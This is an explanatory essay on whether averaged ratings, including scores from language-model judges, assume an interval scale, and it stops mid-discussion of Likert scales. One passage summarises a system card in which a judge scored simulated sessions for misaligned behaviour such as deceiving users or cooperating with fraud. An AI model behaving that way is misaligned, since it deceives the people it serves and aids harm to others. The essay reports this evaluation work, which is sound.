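# Can ratings out of ten be averaged? Human raters, language-model judges and the interval-scale assumption

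## What is averaged when ratings are averaged

A rating is a number that someone picks from a bounded scale, such as 1 to 10, to say how good something is or how much they prefer it. Film sites, hotel sites and staff appraisals rely on ratings, and so does much of AI development. Developers ask people or other language models, called language-model judges or LLM judges, to rate what a language model has written, and then average the ratings. They may use the average to rank models, choose training examples or determine which behaviour a training run reinforces.

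### What the rater sees

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave twelve graduate students and six language models the same rating instructions. Some of the items came from MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test of 80 two-part questions. The rater read the question and a chatbot's answer, then scored the answer from 0 to 5, with one decimal place allowed. The instructions listed helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity as things to consider. They also defined scores up to 1.0 as "Poor", 2.1 to 3.0 as "Average" and above 4.0 as "Excellent". The language models got one extra line saying that they were experts in evaluating MT-Bench.

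Many judge prompts are less detailed than this. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge has to give some reasoning and then a whole number "on a scale of 1-10 for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", with no description of what a 4 or a 7 looks like. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a prompt with a scale from 1 to 9 and a list of seven factors, from helpfulness to ethicality, which the judge has to combine into a single number.

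A rating is meant to measure *latent quality*, the degree of quality that the rater sees in the answer. It is latent because other people can't observe it and see only the number. Suppose one rater gives an answer 6 and another gives it 8. The second rater may think better of the answer, or may think the same of it but give high numbers more readily. Nobody can tell which from the two ratings alone.

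In *pointwise* judging, the rater rates one output at a time; in *pairwise* judging, the rater sees two outputs and says which is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, the judge gives a whole number from 0 to 100 under the pointwise prompt and answers A, B or a tie under the pairwise one. Only pointwise judging needs a scale, and that scale must mean the same thing each time it is used. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), a language model rated replies from 0 to 10 in separate calls, so the researchers had to define the scale in the prompt to make a 6 in one call comparable with a 6 in another. They also had to steer the model away from the middle of the scale, because otherwise its ratings clustered between 5 and 7. But pointwise rating took only 2,400 calls to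 the model, compared with 32,000 for pairwise comparison.

According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting people's preferences, while pointwise judging matters most when someone needs an absolute mark, as in grading against a rubric or building a model that predicts how good an answer is. Average ratings are calculated from pointwise judgments.

### Four different averages

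"The average rating" can refer to different calculations. The most familiar is the average of several raters' scores for one output. For each item, Li and colleagues used the mean of the twelve students' scores as the human rating and the mean of the six models' scores as the machine rating. This assumes that the raters use the numbers in the same way, so that one rater's extra point cancels another's missing point.

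A leaderboard usually shows each model's average rating over many outputs. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) scored five models this way on all 80 MT-Bench questions. Averaging across tasks assumes that a point is worth the same on every task and everywhere on the scale. If a model's rating rises from 3 to 4 on a tax question and falls from 9 to 8 on a poem, its average stays the same.

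Ratings are also averaged over criteria, such as accuracy and tone. An answer that gets 2 for accuracy and 10 for tone averages 6, and so does an answer that gets 6 for both. In a plain mean, a point gained on one criterion makes up for a point lost on another, a trade few people would accept in medical advice. The problem arises in current research, where Zhu and colleagues also tested their models on MindEval, a benchmark for mental-health support whose composite score covers empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness.

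Finally, researchers average over the variation in a single judge's scores. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Researchers can run the model several times and average the scores, or they can skip the repeated runs and use the probability the model assigns to every possible score before it picks one. If it gives 50% to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, the probability-weighted average is 7.7, although the most likely single score is 7. Wang and colleagues found that such averages matched human preferences better than the most likely answer did in 92 of 120 comparisons. Averaging one judge's scores doesn't require two raters to mean the same thing by a number, but it still requires the steps on the scale to be equal. Wang and colleagues note in an appendix that taking this kind of average "assumes linearity".

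One published figure can combine several of these averages. In the MT-Bench experiment of Zhu and colleagues, each model answered every question ten times and five judges scored every answer, giving 4,000 scores per model. Each score was already a mean over the two parts of the question. A reader who sees "8.7" on a chart cannot tell which of these averages produced it or which assumptions it depends on.

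### Noise and bias

People average ratings to reduce error, but averaging reduces random error, not error that all the ratings share. Suppose a room is at 20 degrees and a hundred thermometers each misread it at random, some high and some low, typically by one degree. Their average will typically be off by only a tenth of a degree, because random errors largely cancel, and the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Eurachem's *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty*, a leaflet for chemists, gives this as the reason for averaging repeated measurements, but cautions that the square-root rule does not always apply. If every thermometer also reads two degrees high, the average will be near 22 however many thermometers are used.

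Error that varies at random from one reading to the next is *noise*. Error that keeps pointing the same way is *bias*.

Language-model judges can be very noisy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times over. Differences between the questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in the scores, and variation between runs on the same question accounted for the other 44.7%. If one answer gets a 9 and another gets an 8 in a single run, that is therefore weak evidence that the first is better. Stronger judges may be steadier, and the noise is easy to fix by averaging more runs.

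More judges do much less about a bias that the judges share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, sets out the standard formula. Let each of $k$ judges have a bias with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the biases of any two judges correlate at $\rho$. Then the variance of the panel's average bias is

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

Adding judges reduces the errors that are independent between them but not the errors they share. If twelve judges have biases that correlate at 0.9, as might happen with models trained on much the same data, averaging their ratings reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. Noise falls to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel looks far more precise than a single judge even though it is nearly as biased.

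The correlations in real panels are lower than that, but still large enough to weaken the panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on nine language models that judged about 1,000 items with known correct labels. The panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. These judges were choosing labels, so the 2.18 figure does not carry over directly to ratings on a scale, but models that share errors when choosing labels probably also share them when giving ratings.

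Judges also differ in their biases. The mean scores below, from Zhu and colleagues, are on a scale of 1 to 10, and every judge rated the same five models on the same 80 questions. Each column shows one judge's scores, with the highest in bold.

| Model under test | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | **8.02** | 8.98 | 8.20 | **9.88** | **8.68** |
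| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | **8.67** | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | **9.06** | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | **8.02** | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Three models come first, depending on the judge. Qwen ties for first under its own judgment and comes last under the other four. The statistical margins on these means are at most about a quarter of a point. More questions would narrow them but would not close the two-point gap between Qwen's and Claude's mean ratings of Qwen's answers. Averaging over the five judges helps with that gap, but not with a preference that all five share, which becomes part of the panel's average.

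So it matters what one averages over. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated scores for 120 short texts by learners of English. The example uses a coefficient from 0 to 1 that rises as the scores depend more on the texts and less on the prompt wording, model or run. One call to one model gives 0.74. Five runs of the same prompt and model raise this only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models reach 0.88. Because the scores are simulated, these figures don't describe any actual judge.

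Kishore also biased the simulated model scores towards longer texts. The scores still passed the usual checks of agreement with human raters. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each text. Model scores rose by 0.23 of a point relative to human scores for about every 9.5 extra words.

Arbuzov points out that judges who add the same amount to every model's score cannot change the winner of a leaderboard. A preference for longer answers is more likely to distort the ranking, because some models write longer answers than others.

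### Where the averages go

Developers use ratings for more than leaderboards. They use them to filter training data, keeping the examples that score well, and as a *reward*, the number that a training method pushes a model to increase. They also use ratings to judge whether a new model is safe to release. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which other AI models put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated sessions designed to draw out bad behaviour. A judge model scored each session on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with fraud, with 10 as the top score. The charts show means over all the sessions. Based on these means, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 a slight regression from Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and an improvement on Claude Mythos 5.

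Anthropic describes a lower figure as a lower "rate or severity" of the behaviour, and a mean doesn't distinguish between the two. On a scale that starts at 1, a model averages 2 if it scores 2 in every session, or if it scores 10 in one session out of nine and 1 in the rest. Anyone deciding whether to release the model would want to know which pattern produced the average. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the judge scores nearly every session on every dimension, relevant or not, and the absolute level depends on the mix of scenarios.

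Even a comparison depends on two things. The first is whether the steps on the scale are equal, so that going from 3 to 4 is as large a change in latent quality as going from 8 to 9. A scale with this property is an *interval scale*, and every mean in this section treats its ratings as if they came from one. The second is whether different raters mean the same thing by a number. In the table above, Qwen's scores for the five models all lie within 0.15 of a point of each other, while Claude's span 2.7 points, so a plain mean of the judges gives far more weight to Claude's view of which models are better than to Qwen's. Anthropic used one judge model throughout, which mostly avoids the second problem, but the first applies in full.

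## What an interval scale is, and when a comparison of averages depends on it

The usual definition of an interval scale comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of British scientists had spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure a sensation, such as how loud a tone seems, and could not agree on what measurement means. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered that there are several kinds of measurement. He distinguished them by which changes to a scale's numbers preserve the information in them.

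### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

On an *ordinal scale*, only the order of the numbers carries information. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, which is commonly rated from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond. A mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number, and this would still be true if geologists gave diamond 50 instead of 10. An ordinal scale works equally well after any *order-preserving recoding*, which replaces its numbers with others in the same order but with different spacing.

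Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale because its steps are equal. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as going from 20 to 30. Converting to Fahrenheit keeps the steps equal, because it multiplies every reading by 1.8 and adds 32. Squaring the readings does not, because 10, 20 and 30 become 100, 400 and 900, and the two equal gaps become 300 and 500. The only recodings that preserve both the order of the readings and the equal steps are those that turn $x$ into $ax+b$, with $a$ above 0.

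A *ratio scale* also has a true zero. Length is measured on a ratio scale, and converting inches to centimetres only multiplies each number by 2.54. Adding a constant to each number would make some rods look twice as long as others when they aren't.

| Type of scale | Recodings that keep its information | Example | A claim the numbers can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Hardness of minerals | X is harder than Y |
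| Interval | $ax+b$, with $a$ above 0 | Temperature in Celsius | X is warmer than Y by more than Y is warmer than Z |
| Ratio | $ax$, with $a$ above 0 | Length | X is twice as long as Y |

Stevens listed a fourth type, the nominal scale, for numbers that serve only as labels, like those on football shirts.

Ratings of 6 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 don't justify calling the first "twice as good" as the second. If the developer had numbered the same ten points from 0 to 9, the ratings would be 5 and 2, and the first would look two and a half times as good. Claims like this do get published. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2014) quotes a book's claim that people earning $55,000 were "just 9 percent more satisfied" than people earning $25,000.

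Averaging requires more than an ordinal scale but less than a ratio scale. Stevens held that people should use only statistics that suit the type of scale they have. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, explains that this rule is appealing because something must be wrong if a method leads to different conclusions from two sets of numbers that represent the facts equally well. Statisticians accept the arithmetic behind the rule but still disagree about whether they should have to follow it.

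### Why an average needs the spacing

Write $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ for the average ratings of two models. Recoding every rating $x$ as $ax+b$ turns an average $\bar{x}$ into $a\bar{x}+b$, so the gap between the models becomes

$$(a\bar{x}_A+b)-(a\bar{x}_B+b)=a(\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B)$$

Since $a$ is positive, the gap keeps its sign and the same model leads. Stretching a 1 to 10 scale evenly over 0 to 100 therefore never changes the order of a leaderboard.

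Uneven recodings can change it. Suppose a judge gives model A a 7 on every prompt, and gives model B a 5 on half the prompts and a 10 on the other half. Model B leads by 7.5 to 7. Now recode the scale like this:

| Original rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |

Model A now averages 8, ahead of Model B, which still averages 7.5 because 5 and 10 are unchanged. Both sets of numbers rank the individual answers in the same order. If the ratings convey only that order, the data don't support preferring one set to the other or calling either model better on average.

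The comparison depends on where a 7 lies between a 5 and a 10. A's average is the value assigned to a 7, and B's is halfway between the values assigned to a 5 and a 10. B wins on the original scale because a 7 is closer to a 5 than to a 10, while A wins on the recoded scale because a 7 is closer to a 10. The recoded values may represent quality more accurately if a 5 means that the answer contains a serious mistake and a 7 means that it is sound but plain. The original values may be more accurate if the judge reserves 10 for rare brilliance. A's average overtakes B's once the steps between 5 and 7 are, on average, more than one and a half times as large as those between 7 and 10, which is not an extreme departure from equal spacing.

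The same reasoning works for any two sets of ratings. Let $h_k$ be the number that stands for scale point $k$, and let $S_A(k)$ be the share of model A's ratings at or above that point. Every answer earns at least $h_1$, plus one further step for each higher scale point it reaches. The gap between the averages is therefore

$$\bar{h}_A-\bar{h}_B=\sum_{k=2}^{10}(h_k-h_{k-1})\,[S_A(k)-S_B(k)]$$

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, derive an equivalent formula from the share of ratings at or below each point on the scale. The first bracket is the size of a step between points, and the second is one model's advantage at that step. Model A leads by 50 percentage points in the share of ratings that reach 6 and 7, and model B leads by the same amount at 8, 9 and 10. If all steps count equally, B has the higher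 average because it leads at three steps and A leads at only two. A recoding changes how much each step counts but doesn't change the shares.

Recoding can also favour the more erratic group. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, retells an example by the mathematician Fred Roberts, in which two groups each have three ratings on a five-point scale. One group has 4, 4 and 4, and the other has 5, 4 and 1, so the steady group has the higher average, 4 against 3.33. Roberts then recodes the five points as 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200, and the erratic group has the higher average, 101 against 100. Fisher notes that the order would be more likely to stay the same if the two groups had similar spreads. The risk is greatest when comparing a consistent model with an uneven one.

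More data won't solve this problem. If model B keeps getting 5s and 10s, testing it on ten thousand more prompts will only estimate its average of 7.5 more precisely. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this criticism of leaderboards, which it says routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data.

### Why fixed endpoints don't fix the spacing

The recoding above left 1 and 10 unchanged. Fixing the worst and best ratings limits how far the values in between can move, but doesn't determine them. With 1 and 10 fixed, a recoding can still give either A or B a lead of up to 4.5 points.

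Makers of thermometers ran into the same problem. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) recounts, it remained even after scientists had learned to produce reliable freezing and boiling points. Fill one thermometer with mercury and another with alcohol, mark both 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and divide the tube between the marks into equal parts. The two will agree at the marks and disagree elsewhere, because the liquids expand at different rates as they warm. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, gives the readings:

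| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three thermometers put these temperatures in the same order, but the water thermometer rises by 5 degrees over the first quarter of the mercury scale and by 43 degrees over the last quarter.

To choose between thermometer liquids, people needed to produce a known temperature in the middle of the scale. In 1772 De Luc mixed measured amounts of hot and cold water and calculated how warm the mixture should be. On a scale with boiling water at 80, when the mixture should have been at 40, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc preferred mercury. But the calculation assumed that each extra degree takes the same amount of heat, and later scientists challenged that assumption, so equal spacing was hard to establish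 even for temperature.

Stevens called a scale an interval scale only if there was some operation for finding equal intervals. Asking a judge for a number from 1 to 10 doesn't provide one, and nobody can mix an answer worth 1 with an answer worth 10 to get one worth 5.5. Describing the points in between in the prompt doesn't provide one either. The descriptions may help the judge decide which answers deserve a 5 and which deserve a 7, but the difference in quality between the two descriptions is still unknown.

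### Comparisons that no recoding can reverse

In some comparisons, the spacing between scale points doesn't affect which average is higher. One set of ratings has *stochastic dominance* over another if at least as large a share of it lies at or above every scale point, and a larger share at some point. In the formula above, every advantage is then either zero or belongs to the model with the dominant ratings. Since every step has positive size, that model has the higher average under every order-preserving recoding.

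If each model is ahead on some steps of the scale, a recoding can give either one the higher average by making the steps where that model is ahead large enough and the others small enough. A ranking of averages therefore survives every recoding if and only if one model dominates the other, as Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*

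A third model, C, gets a 6 on half the prompts and a 10 on the other half. The table gives the share of each model's ratings at or above each point from 5 up.

| Model | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A is ahead of B at 6 and 7 and behind from 8 up, so neither dominates. C is ahead of B at 6 and level with it everywhere else, so C dominates B, and no recoding can give B the higher average. This holds even if C gets its 6s on the prompts where B gets its 10s, and so scores lower than B on half the prompts, because dominance depends on each model's ratings as a whole, regardless of which prompts they came from.

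Comparing C with A shows why trying one or two recodings isn't a proper test. C leads by 8 to 7 on the original scale and by 8.25 to 8 on the recoded one. But C doesn't dominate A, and if a 7 were recoded as 9 instead of 8, A would lead by 9 to 8.25.

Even dominance shows only which average is higher, because the size of the gap depends on how the scale is numbered. C leads B by half a point on the original scale and by three quarters of a point on the recoded one. A developer who wants to say that one change to a model helped twice as much as another therefore needs a scale with equal steps, even if both changes clearly helped.

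Checking for dominance requires only the number of ratings at each point, but a reader can't do it from the two averages alone. When dominance fails, the same counts can be used to calculate how unequal the steps would have to be to reverse the result. Kaiser and Vendrik do this for a well-known puzzle in American survey data from 1973 to 2006. As income per head rose, fewer people called themselves "very happy", but fewer also called themselves "not too happy". Coding the three answers as 1, 2 and 3 makes average happiness fall slightly. Kaiser and Vendrik calculate that it rises instead if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". They find that ratio intuitively plausible, though no coding made the rise statistically significant. Arguing about whether 2.11 is believable is more productive than arguing about whether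 ratings are ordinal.

### What the median keeps and loses

The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are in order. Chen and colleagues define it as the lowest value with at least half of the ratings at or below it. By that definition, A's median is 7 and B's is 5, and after the recoding they are 8 and 5. An order-preserving recoding can change the number attached to the middle answer but not which answer is in the middle, so A's median stays higher than B's under every such recoding.

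When the number of ratings is even, much software calculates the median by averaging the middle two. B's middle two ratings are 5 and 10, so its median is 7.5. That is higher than A's median on the original scale (7.5 to 7) but lower on the recoded one (7.5 to 8), so the order reverses, as it does with the mean. Stevens warned against interpolating this way on ordinal data because it assumes that the points on the scale are equally spaced, which is the assumption in doubt.

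The median is robust because it ignores nearly everything about the ratings except the middle one. A model that gets a 7 on 51% of prompts and a 1 on the rest has a median of 7, and so does a model that gets a 7 on 51% and a 10 on the rest. Few people would consider those two models equally good. Changing a single rating can also move the median a lot. If one of B's many 5s became a 10, B's median would go from 5 to 10. And since a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10 allows only ten medians, a leaderboard of similar models would have many ties.

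Medians are worst where rare failures matter most. On Anthropic's misbehaviour scale, a model that always scores 2 can have the same average as one that usually scores 1 but occasionally scores 10. The second model looks better by the median, which is 1 rather than 2, but anyone worried about serious misconduct would probably prefer the first.

### Bond and Lang's argument

Everything so far has treated a rating as a single amount of quality whose size is unknown. The published version of *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) raises a deeper difficulty for researchers who compare the average happiness of two groups using surveys with only a few possible answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy".

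1. Happiness varies continuously, so each answer covers a band of it. A person says "very happy" when their happiness passes some internal threshold. As Bond puts it in Purdue University's *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), "not everyone who says they're pretty happy feels the same".
2. The top and bottom bands have no outer edge. Someone just past the threshold and someone far past it both answer "very happy".
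3. The survey records how many people are in each band, but not how they are spread out inside it.
4. Happiness is itself ordinal. It has no natural unit, so any order-preserving stretch of the underlying happiness fits the answers equally well.
5. One group therefore has the higher average under every such stretch only if its underlying happiness dominates the other group's.
6. The answers almost never establish that kind of dominance.

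Bond and Lang conclude that the ranking of the averages is not *identified*, meaning that the same answers are compatible with either order. They reach this conclusion even while assuming, for the sake of argument, that everyone uses the same thresholds. The problem is worse if people's thresholds differ.

The sixth step needs the most support. If a researcher assumes nothing about how happiness is spread inside the bands, a three-answer survey can show that one group is happier on average only under three conditions. The happier group must have nobody in the bottom band, since those people could be arbitrarily miserable. The other group must have nobody in the top band, since those people could be arbitrarily happy. The happier group's share in the top band must also be at least as large as the other group's share in the middle band. In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) looked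 for pairs of groups that met these conditions in nine areas of happiness research and found none.

Researchers usually deal with this by assuming a shape, most often a normal distribution (a bell curve). They can then calculate each group's average and spread from the three shares. But if two bell curves have different spreads, the wider one has more people at both extremes, so neither dominates. Stretching the scale at one extreme will then reverse the order of the averages. This can be avoided only if the spreads are exactly equal, and in large samples two estimated spreads almost never are.

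In an example from the 2014 working paper, two groups answer like this (the labels are changed here to avoid confusion with the models above):

| Answer | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 15% |
| Pretty happy | 25% | 30% |
| Not too happy | 55% | 55% |

Group X looks happier than Group Y. Its answers dominate Y's, so no renumbering of the three answers that keeps their order can put Y ahead. But if we assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and put the two thresholds between answers at 0 and 1, Y is happier on average, at −0.14 compared with −0.18 for X. X has more people above the upper threshold and fewer between the two, which only a wider curve can fit. The wider curve also puts X's bottom 55% further down, which lowers its average by more than the extra happiness at the top raises it.

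This doesn't show that Group Y is happier, because the result depends on the bell curve, and nothing in the answers supports that shape over others. But the argument does go further than the point about spacing. In the example of models A and B, every 7 moved to 8 together, so it was enough to know how far apart the scale points were. Here, even if the thresholds were known to be evenly spaced, the people inside each band could still differ in ways that nobody recorded. Dominance in the ratings means that no renumbering of the scale can reverse a comparison, but it doesn't guarantee dominance in what the ratings are meant to measure.

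Bond and Lang anticipate the objection that this is trite, since one can always imagine that one group's "very happy" people are much happier than the other's. They reply that the answers suggest the groups have different spreads, which makes a reversal more than a logical possibility.

The same thing happens with real data. In the Moving to Opportunity experiment, American families in public housing got vouchers to move to areas with less poverty. At a long-term follow-up, 26.2% of those who had moved were very happy and 17.4% were not too happy, compared with 24.2% and 28.8% in a comparable control group, so the movers' answers dominate. If happiness in each group is assumed to follow a bell curve, the movers' average is also higher, at 0.60 against 0.44, but the control group has the wider spread. Bond and Lang replace each happiness value $u$ with $e^{cu}$, which stretches the top of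 the scale more as $c$ grows. Once $c$ passes 1.33, the control group is happier on average. They suggest that moving may have made both extreme happiness and extreme unhappiness rarer.

Such stretches can greatly change a whole league table. Bond and Lang ranked 57 countries by average happiness, first with the top of the scale strongly stretched and then with the bottom stretched. Ghana fell from 1st to 55th, while Great Britain stayed between 2nd and 8th in every version they tried.

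Some reversals need odd assumptions, as Bond and Lang admit. Women's reported happiness in the United States fell relative to men's after the 1970s. To turn this into a relative rise, Bond and Lang had to assume that all the "very happy" people fell within a range of about 0.02 while 5% of the population lay below −250. It would also be hard to defend all their reversals at once, because reversing the voucher result means stretching the top of the scale, while making American happiness rise with income means stretching the bottom. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals "highly speculative" when no renumbering of the answers could produce them.

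In a revised draft from December 2014, Bond and Lang say that their point is purely statistical and holds for any ordinal scale with a few categories that stand for something continuous. They mention pain scores and restaurant hygiene grades, and ratings of chatbot answers also fit. Ten points leave less room for hidden variation than three, and Bond and Lang accept that a finer scale becomes less plausible as a threat to dominance in the ratings as the number of categories grows. The premise about open-ended bands fits essays better than sums, because one essay that earns a 10 may be far better than another, while the answer to a sum is either right or wrong.

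Extra points on the scale don't help much if the judge rarely uses them. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini, acting as a judge, gave two models averages close to 10. Most of the difference between two such models may be among answers that all get the top rating, where the ratings don't capture it.

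## The dispute over averaging ordinal data

Psychologists and statisticians have argued about averaging ratings ever since Stevens published his types of scale in 1946. The case against it is short:

1. Ratings are ordinal.
2. A mean is meaningful only if the numbers come from an interval scale.
3. The mean of a set of ratings is therefore meaningless.

A claim is "meaningless" in this sense if its truth depends on how the scale is numbered. The claim in the previous section that model B beats model A is an example. Critics have disputed both premises.

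Recoding can also change whether a difference between averages is statistically significant. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021) gives the example of four people who say how satisfied they are with their lives. The two who own pets choose the top two of four answers and the two who don't choose the bottom two, so the pet owners have the higher average under any coding that keeps the answers in order. With the answers coded as 1, 2, 3 and 4, a t test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, gives a p-value of 0.106. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, relative to the noise, about one time in ten, which most researchers would not count as a finding. With the same answers coded as 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002, the p-value drops below 0.001. A test that uses only the ranks gives 0.33 both times.

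### Lord's football numbers

The best-known argument against the second premise is a comic story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953). Professor X teaches students never to add test scores, because the scores are ordinal, but locks the office door and calculates means in secret. The professor has a breakdown out of guilt and retires. The university then lets the professor sell football players cloth numbers for their uniforms from a vending machine stocked with 100 quadrillion two-digit numbers.

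The freshman team soon complains that its 1,600 numbers are too low and that the sophomores are laughing at them. A statistician works out that the whole stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's numbers average 50.3. The professor protests that these numbers are only labels and that nobody can add them. "The numbers don't know that," says the statistician, who divides the gap by the typical error in the mean of 1,600 random draws:

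$$\frac{54.3-50.3}{16.0/\sqrt{1600}}=10$$

Whatever the distribution of the numbers, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times, so someone has probably tampered with the machine. The professor draws over a billion more samples to check, and only two have means further from 54.3 than the freshmen's. Lord had a serious purpose. He worked for the Educational Testing Service, an American organisation that produces exams, and a year earlier, in *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores* (1952), he had complained of a popular "libel" on test scores and the statistics calculated from them.

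Lord's critics accepted the arithmetic but denied that it revealed anything about the players. Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, pointed out that if Bob Smyth wears number 2 and Joe Faguda wears number 6, three Bob Smyths add up to one Joe Faguda, which is absurd even though three 2s do make 6.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, explain that the statistician's conclusion still makes sense because it concerns the machine. A machine's bias towards low numbers can have equal steps even though the numbers only label players. Mixing equal numbers of draws from two machines gives a mean halfway between the machines' own means, much as De Luc mixed hot and cold water to find a temperature halfway between them. On this reading, Lord's story is consistent with Stevens's rule. They add that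 Lord conceded, in a little-read reply of 1954, that researchers who want a conclusion about an ordinal property that doesn't depend on the numbering should use methods that don't rely on the spacing.

The same distinction applies to ratings of AI outputs. Suppose a judge's ratings of a chatbot average 8.4 in June and 7.9 in July on the same thousand prompts. The developer can test whether chance explains the drop and, if it doesn't, conclude that the chatbot or the judge has changed. That conclusion is about the process that produces the ratings, so it doesn't require the steps between ratings to be equal. To conclude that the average quality of the answers fell by half a point, the developer must assume that the ratings measure quality on an interval scale.

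### Whether the question determines the scale

In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue that data don't have a fixed scale type. They describe a reception where guests received numbered raffle tickets in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest compared the number with her own ticket to see whether she had won, which treats 126 as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. Another guest, holding ticket 56, realised that he had arrived too early to win, which treats it as a position in an order. All three readings were correct, so nobody could have said in advance which statistics suited the ticket numbers.

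Velleman and Wilkinson recommend starting from what one wants to learn, then checking whether the conclusion requires a kind of scale that the data could plausibly have. This is a good objection to a blanket ban on means. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know a model's average quality, because they must still check whether the steps between ratings are equal.

Williams makes the related objection that a researcher who codes four answers as 1 to 4 may not care whether the result would hold if the codes were 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002. That is reasonable for such a strange recoding. But the recoding that put model A ahead of model B moved no point on the scale by more than one, and a researcher who ignores such a small change needs a reason to prefer the original spacing.

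Even on a scale with equal steps, the result can depend on which quantity is averaged. Velleman and Wilkinson cite the psychologist Norman Anderson's observation that the duration and the speed of a process can both be valid interval scales and yet give different statistical results. Suppose two cyclists each ride 10 kilometres on each of two days. The first takes 30 minutes both days, and the second takes 20 minutes one day and 42 the next. The second cyclist is slower by average time, at 31 minutes against 30, but faster by average speed, at about 22 kilometres an hour against 20. Someone who averages the quality of answers has to make a similar choice between measures if quality could mean either the time an answer saves or how much a reader learns per minute.

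Velleman and Wilkinson also report an argument by the statistician John Tukey that bears on the first premise. An instrument with small calibration errors that vary along its range doesn't strictly measure on an interval scale, but treating its readings as ordinal would throw away a lot of information. The steps between ratings might likewise be only moderately unequal. If so, a comparison of averages could be safe whenever only very uneven steps would reverse it.

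### Many items and one item

Psychologists often defend averages by saying that a total over many questions is close to interval data even if the answers to each question are ordinal. The usual example of such a question is the Likert item, a statement such as "This course was useful" with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Medical educators had a sharp exchange about averaging these answers.

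Jamieson (2004), in *Likert scales*, objects that researchers routinely average such answers without stating, let alone defending, the assumption that the steps between them are equal. Jamieson paraphrases an earlier paper's remark that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half", even when the two words are given numbers. Jamieson also repeats another writer's test, that anyone who claims to have an interval scale should be able to answer "3 what?" for a score of 3. Jamieson would instead use medians or report the percentage who gave each answer.

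Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, reply that Jamieson confused single items with scales made up of several. They say that the total of at least eight reasonably related items behaves like interval data. They compare items to atoms and scales to molecules, which have properties that their atoms lack. They also cite simulations showing that the F-test, a standard test for differences between averages, remains reliable unless the data severely violate its assumptions.

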